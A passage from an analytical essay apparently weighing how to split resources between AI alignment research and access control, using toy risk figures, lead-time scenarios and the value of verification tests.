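| Access control does nothing about accidents | P = 0.75 |
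| A unit of alignment removes a twentieth of accident risk instead of a tenth | Any P |

The fourth row may be the most realistic, because dependable systems make long harmful plans more likely to succeed. The last row matters most to anyone who doubts that current alignment research works. If that research is half as effective as assumed, access control is the better use of the next unit of resources, even when accidents are certain to remain a problem.

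Alignment work can also raise P. If each unit raised P by one percentage point, as well as removing a tenth of the accident risk, the crossing point would move from 0.64 to 0.77. If each unit raised P by two percentage points, the crossing point would be 0.90. This may count one benefit twice, because making goal-setting reliable is one way to remove accident risk. Success would also add some misuse risk if dependable systems help attackers. With the fourth row's figures, that would cancel over a quarter of the gain from raising P.

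Lead times can matter more than P. Suppose dangerous systems will arrive in five years, strong security takes five years to build, and alignment work takes two. A planner with one team should put it on security first, whatever the value of P. If the team starts with alignment and turns to security after three years, security will be ready three years late. If it starts with security and another team starts alignment by the end of the third year, both will be ready in time. RAND gave five years as an example for its highest security level for model weights, so the assumption about security is reasonable. The two-year estimate for alignment is much more doubtful, because nobody knows how long an unsolved research problem will take. If alignment also needs five years, work on both has to start now.

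Verification also helps planners decide how to allocate resources. At P = 0.5, a planner who could learn whether goal-setting was reliable before allocating the ten units would put them all into access control if it was and all into alignment if it was not. This would reduce expected risk from 8.0% to 6.9%, a larger reduction than two extra units of ordinary work would bring.

A misleading test would increase risk. If goal-setting were unreliable, a planner who kept the six-to-four split would face a risk of about 12.7%, while one who trusted a false pass and moved everything into access control would face about 16.5%. If a test passed every reliable method but also half of the unreliable ones, a planner who believed it would be no better off than one who had no test.
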